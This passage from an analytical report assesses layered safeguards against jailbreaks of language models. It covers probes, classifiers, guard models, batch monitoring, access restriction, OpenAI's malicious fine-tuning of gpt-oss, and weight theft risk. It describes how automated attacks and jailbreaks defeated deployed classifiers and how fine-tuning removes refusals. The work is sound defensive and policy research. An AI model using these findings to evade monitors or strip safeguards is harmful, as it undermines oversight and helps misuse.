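| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic reports that the final system uses about 1% more compute, compared with 23.7% more for the 2025 classifiers. The new design explains less of the fall in refusals than of the fall in added compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the first system in their table already had a rate of only 0.073%.

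The evidence suggests that the final system is harder to jailbreak, but it isn't conclusive. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The bounty terms, the questions and the guarded model also changed between tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Outside experts found some for the version with two classifiers and no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

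These classifiers also cover only a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that it took 5 hours to get answers about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but the institute eventually broke every system it tested. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That gap may be partly explained by open-weight models' lack of outer layers, and also by differences in how the models were trained.

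### Why a compact signal can help the provider

The linear structure that makes refusal easy to delete also lets a provider detect harmful text with little compute. If a model's activations separate harmful from harmless text along one direction, w, a probe can score each token with one dot product. An outside attacker has neither the activations nor w, so they can't compute how close a prompt came to triggering the probe. They can only see whether the service blocked it.

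Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on exchanges labeled harmful or harmless, so it doesn't have to use the refusal direction and may still work when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing. It should help more against the persona prompts Chua and colleagues tested, which left the harm signal strong, than against PAIR, which weakened it.

The signal is also more spread out than a single direction at one layer. Cunningham and colleagues' probe performed best when it used activations from all layers, with about 1.4% of the test attacks succeeding.

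Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared their preferred probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. All three checked only prompts. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Prompts | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
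|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate short security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection, missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

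The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, which hides a short attack in a long text. Suppose each harmful token scores 10 and every other token scores −1. With 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 1,000, the average is 0.1, just above zero. With the same 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 100,000, it is −0.99. The preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the length of the rest of the prompt matters much less.

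The preferred probe's overall error was close to Flash's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. If 10 in a million prompts were attacks, a false alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms, so a provider that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly block honest users.

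Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using Flash only when the probe's score was not clearly high or low. With Flash checking 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty is wide. They acknowledge that none of this does much to stop attackers who adapt to the defense.

A hidden probe can fail even against attackers who don't adapt to it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna 7B, a small open model with weak refusal training. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 jailbreak prompts from an attack that could check candidates against it. Prompts developed without any safeguard did almost as well, succeeding on 76% of requests without the probe and 75% with it. Hiding a probe is therefore not enough if jailbreaks already move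 activations out of the range it flags.

### Whether the layers fail together

As with refusal mechanisms inside a model, a second layer helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attack prompts that get past each layer, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures on the same prompts. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

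If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when the correlation ρ between their misses is 0, 5.5% when ρ = 0.5, and 10% when ρ = 1.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's layers miss different attacks. On a sample of prompts from the first red-teaming program, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. Sharma and colleagues don't report how the output classifier performed on its own in this test, so ρ is unknown.

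In the newer system, the scores of two separate classifiers on jailbreak attempts correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a classifier's. Combining the probe with one classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, probably because the probe uses the guarded model's activations, while each classifier computes its own. However, these results come from saved prompts, and an attacker who can keep trying may find prompts that get past both the probe and the classifier.

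The order of the layers matters too. In Anthropic's system, the large classifier scores only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so attacks that the probe scores low never reach it. Suppose the probe passes on 98% of attacks and the classifier stops 95% of those. Together they stop 93%. If both checked every exchange, either could block it, and they failed independently, they would stop 99.9%, but they would use more compute and raise more false alarms. Anthropic reduces the number of attacks the probe misses by making it very sensitive, so that it passes on 110 exchanges for every one that the system refuses.

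### One strong guard in a stack of seven

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, including a guard model (an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks prompts and answers), two probes, filters for odd-looking text, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. The attack recombined ready-made sentences into a prompt for each of 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated the attack three times.

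Three measurements are easy to confuse. The first measures whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard. The second measures whether the same prompt gets past both, which is what the formula describes. The third measures how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack, which can't be determined from the first two.

For the separately written prompts, the correlation between pairs of safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this agreement probably arises because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, not because the safeguards share a weakness, since two runs of the attack against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. On identical prompts, two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so a high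 correlation can occur simply because both safeguards are inactive.

Attacks on the assembled stack gave a clearer result.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests that got no answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. With it in place, the other six safeguards added no detectable protection, but they more than tripled the number of harmless requests that went unanswered. Without it, more than half the attacks succeeded, so a system with seven safeguards can still have a single point of failure.

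Testing each safeguard separately would have made the combination look better than it was. From those tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that 47% of attacks would get past the six weaker safeguards together, but 57% did. They also predicted that the full stack would leave 60% of harmless requests unanswered, but it left 83% unanswered. Some safeguards change the prompt or the answer, which affects how the others respond.

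The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attack. In a second attack, another language model rewrote each request based on the target's reply. This attack tried about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first, but still succeeded on 19% of attempts against the guard model. With no safeguard, it succeeded on only 22%, so the guard model contributed very little to stopping the 81% of attempts that Alotaibi and Ahmed credit it with blocking.

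The system prompt that encourages refusal, by contrast, did nothing against the first attack but reduced the second from 22% to 7%. This is the study's best evidence for keeping safeguards of different kinds, because each safeguard worked against an attack that the other mostly missed. However, when the system prompt was the only safeguard, 39% of harmless requests went unanswered.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to commercial services. Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, Alotaibi and Ahmed's second target, are small models from 2023. On Llama 2, none of 300 attempts got past all seven safeguards. Without the guard model, 6% of attempts succeeded, compared with a predicted 1%.

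### Monitoring many queries together

In 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated black-box attack, run from accounts exempt from bans, had defeated two leading classifiers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The 660,000 queries used against Anthropic's classifier cost $330, which doesn't include the months the team spent developing the attack. Defenders also can't count on a jailbreak making the model much less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest jailbreak evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' abilities by less than 5%.

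The attack cost $330, or a twentieth of a cent per query, so price alone would deter almost no one. But it set off many flags, which would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately does not use earlier flags. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across traffic.

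Suppose, as an invented example, that the service flags half the queries and closes an account after 100 flags. An attack that needs 660,000 queries would use up 3,300 accounts. At $5 per account, the attacker would pay $16,500 for accounts, 50 times the price of the queries. The cost could rise further if the provider linked the accounts through their payment details or similar prompts and closed them together.

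The provider also has to avoid banning honest customers. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 2,000 queries gets one flag on average, while a company that sends 660,000 gets 330. If the provider set a limit on total flags, it would therefore ban large customers, so the share of queries flagged is a better signal. That share also varies with a customer's work. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist could collect flags much faster than other users.

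Monitoring across many queries adds redundancy that another classifier may not, because an attacker searching for a prompt that fools several classifiers at once leaves a record of failed attempts. This protection is strongest during the search. Someone who already has a working universal jailbreak, or who prepared one on a surrogate model, may send only a few queries and set off no flags. If monitoring detects the misuse later, the provider can only ban the account and retrain the classifier.

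### Restricting access to dangerous capabilities

A provider can also restrict who may use a capability. It might verify the identity and purpose of security companies or biology laboratories, give them a version with looser filters, and block the same requests from everyone else. This would help most where legitimate and harmful requests look alike. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of legitimate short security questions. If the people who need those answers had approved accounts, the provider could apply stricter filters to other customers without blocking them.

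Restricting some requests to approved accounts doesn't share the classifiers' weaknesses, because the wording of a prompt can't change which account sent it. An attacker would have to deceive the approval process, steal an approved account, or recruit someone who has one. But if the provider enforces the restriction only with a classifier that recognizes restricted requests, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier also gets past the restriction. Serving unapproved customers a separate model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would avoid this dependence on the classifier, but the provider would have to train and run another model.

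## The gpt-oss release and the risk that closed weights become available

A hosted service's safeguards protect a model only while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Before OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it assumed that attackers could remove the models' refusals, so its researchers asked how dangerous the larger model would be without them. The same question matters for closed models, because someone may steal the weights or the developer may publish them later.

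### Testing the model that an attacker would build

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that developers had estimated the risk of open releases by how often the model refused unsafe prompts. This measures only the released version, which an attacker can modify. The researchers instead modified a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b themselves, as an attacker might, in a process they call malicious fine-tuning.

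The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant training data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI that improves itself, but the researchers left it out because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level.

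For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it worked, and gave it material that included laboratory protocols with planted errors to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

The researchers compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model through jailbreaks. When an open model refused, they used jailbreaks on it.

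| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below | One point above |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

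SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with the researchers. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI also thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do.

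That comparison probably favors gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models. They acknowledge that comparing each release only with existing models could miss a series of small increases in risk that together reach a dangerous level. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### What outside reviewers questioned

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the fine-tuning method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, but METR's table lists eight. METR considered six of the recommendations urgent and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. But the review was narrow, because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether it should release the model. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to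 get OpenAI's approval for the published text.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. METR considered the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests knowledge of published protocols, especially important to the decision because o3 had not beaten the expert score on it. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold.

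The assumptions about the attacker also excluded some real possibilities. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with few resources could then misuse a model they couldn't have built.

### Why capability replaces the number of refusal mechanisms

An attacker of the kind that Wallace and colleagues imagined has two expenses:

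total cost = cost of removing refusals + cost of adding dangerous skills

If several refusal mechanisms made Arditi and colleagues' $5 edit 40 times as expensive, it would cost $200, or 0.02% of a million-dollar budget. The attacker would end up with the same model, and the evaluation would give the same scores. The number of mechanisms would matter only if removing them all used much of the budget or damaged the model's abilities.

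The long biology questions show the difference between measuring refusal and measuring capability. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored above the experts. More refusal mechanisms would have left the first score at zero and probably wouldn't have changed the second. On the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, so there were no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. It failed because it mismanaged its time, had trouble with its tools and gave up too early.

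A developer who expects attackers to remove refusals can try to make the model less capable of harm. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material before training and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model without the same cuts, not to refuse. The two then performed about equally on biology tests, so the cuts had no clear effect, though more thorough filtering might still work.

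A finding that a model lacks dangerous skills is also weak evidence about later models. By October 2026, an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The edited GLM-5.3-Flash refused none of the cybercrime prompts from HarmBench. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was safe enough without its refusals, but that argument may be harder to make for newer open models.

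### How access to a closed model can change

A provider can't be sure that its private weights will stay private. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, sets out five levels of security. According to a summary of the same title from Irregular, the company of one of the report's authors, the report identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs, level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a target that a state has prioritized attacking.

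In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) says this rating suggests protection against conventional attacks but not against espionage by technically advanced states. SecurityWeek notes that a provider may not learn of a theft, because a skilled attacker can copy the weights file without altering it. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

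Releasing the weights later has the same effect on refusal as a theft, since anyone can then edit the model. But the developer chooses when to release them, and can first run a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. A theft may come without warning, so the developer has to do any testing of the model without refusals while the weights are still private.

Attackers may also get similar capabilities from another company's open model. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, and counted an open model as caught up once the closed model's lead was no longer statistically significant. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raised the lag to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend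 to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't release all their best closed models.

The lag also depends on the skill. The UK AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models on cybersecurity tasks and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI later estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

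Protecting a closed model's refusal mechanism matters less once an equally capable open model is released, even though the release doesn't expose that mechanism, because an attacker can edit the open model instead. Stolen weights are therefore most useful to an attacker before open models are equally capable.

### A worked comparison of expected costs

All the probabilities and dollar amounts in this example are invented. Suppose that a new closed model is six months ahead of the best open ones. During that time, prompt attacks on the hosted service would cause $2 million in harm. If the weights got out at the start, attackers would cause an extra $1 billion in harm, spread evenly over the six months. The chance of this is 5%, made up of a 4% chance of theft and a 1% chance that the developer publishes the weights. The expected loss is

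$2 million + 0.05 × $1,000 million = $52 million

About 96% of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the closed weights become available, even though that probably won't happen. A developer who considered only attacks on the hosted service would miss nearly all the expected harm.

Suppose also that building several refusal mechanisms costs $3 million and halves the harm from prompt attacks, which saves $1 million. On that basis, the developer shouldn't build them. But they might also delay someone who gets the weights. If removing them takes a fraction w of the six months, then

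expected saving = $1 million + 0.05 × w × $1,000 million

The saving exceeds the $3 million cost when w is above 4%, or about a week. A weakness that isn't worth fixing behind an API can therefore be worth fixing if there is a small chance that the weights will become available and the fix would cause a long enough delay. The table compares two possible delays, in millions of dollars, with a security program that also costs $3 million and halves the chance of theft.

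| Measure | Saved on the hosted service | Saved on the risk that weights get out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several mechanisms, two-day delay | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Several mechanisms, 18-day delay | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Security that halves the chance of theft | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Published experiments give little reason to expect a delay of even two days. In Young's tests, switching to the editing method that doesn't look for a refusal direction added about an hour to the median search, which is 0.02% of six months. The largest closed models would take longer to edit, and the defenses that slow editing most may slow it further there, but no one has measured this.

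The answer changes if the developer is certain to publish the weights. A two-day delay would then prevent about $11 million of the $1 billion in harm, which is more than the delay costs. But nearly $990 million in harm would remain, so the delay couldn't justify the release. The developer would have to make the model less capable of harm or keep the weights private, which is why OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss depended on the model's capability.

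### Spending on security instead

The example supports the objection that spending on securing weights may reduce risk more than spending on extra safety mechanisms inside the model. To save as much as the security program, the extra mechanisms would have to delay attackers by about 68 days. The attackers most likely to get through strong security are also among those the extra mechanisms would delay least. For example, a state that can break into a well-defended company probably has the engineers and processors to retrain a model.

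Assuming that both measures cost the same may make security look better than it is, though. ProtoThema reports that stronger protection would require tighter access controls and more investment, and could slow development. In the example, halving the chance of theft is worth at most $20 million, and reaching a higher RAND level might cost far more. The two measures can also complement each other. After the security program reduces the total risk of escape to 3%, mechanisms that cause an 18-day delay would still save $4 million.

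Securing the weights also doesn't stop competitors from catching up. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the know-how behind a model is much harder to contain than its weights because it spreads through code, documents and conversations. A competitor may also train on a closed model's answers. US officials accused the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 of doing this, although Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that no outsider knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from it.

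If competitors caught up in four months instead of six, the extra harm from stolen weights would fall to about $667 million, and halving the chance of theft would save $13 million instead of $20 million. A two-day delay would still save $0.6 million, because it would prevent the same two days of harm.
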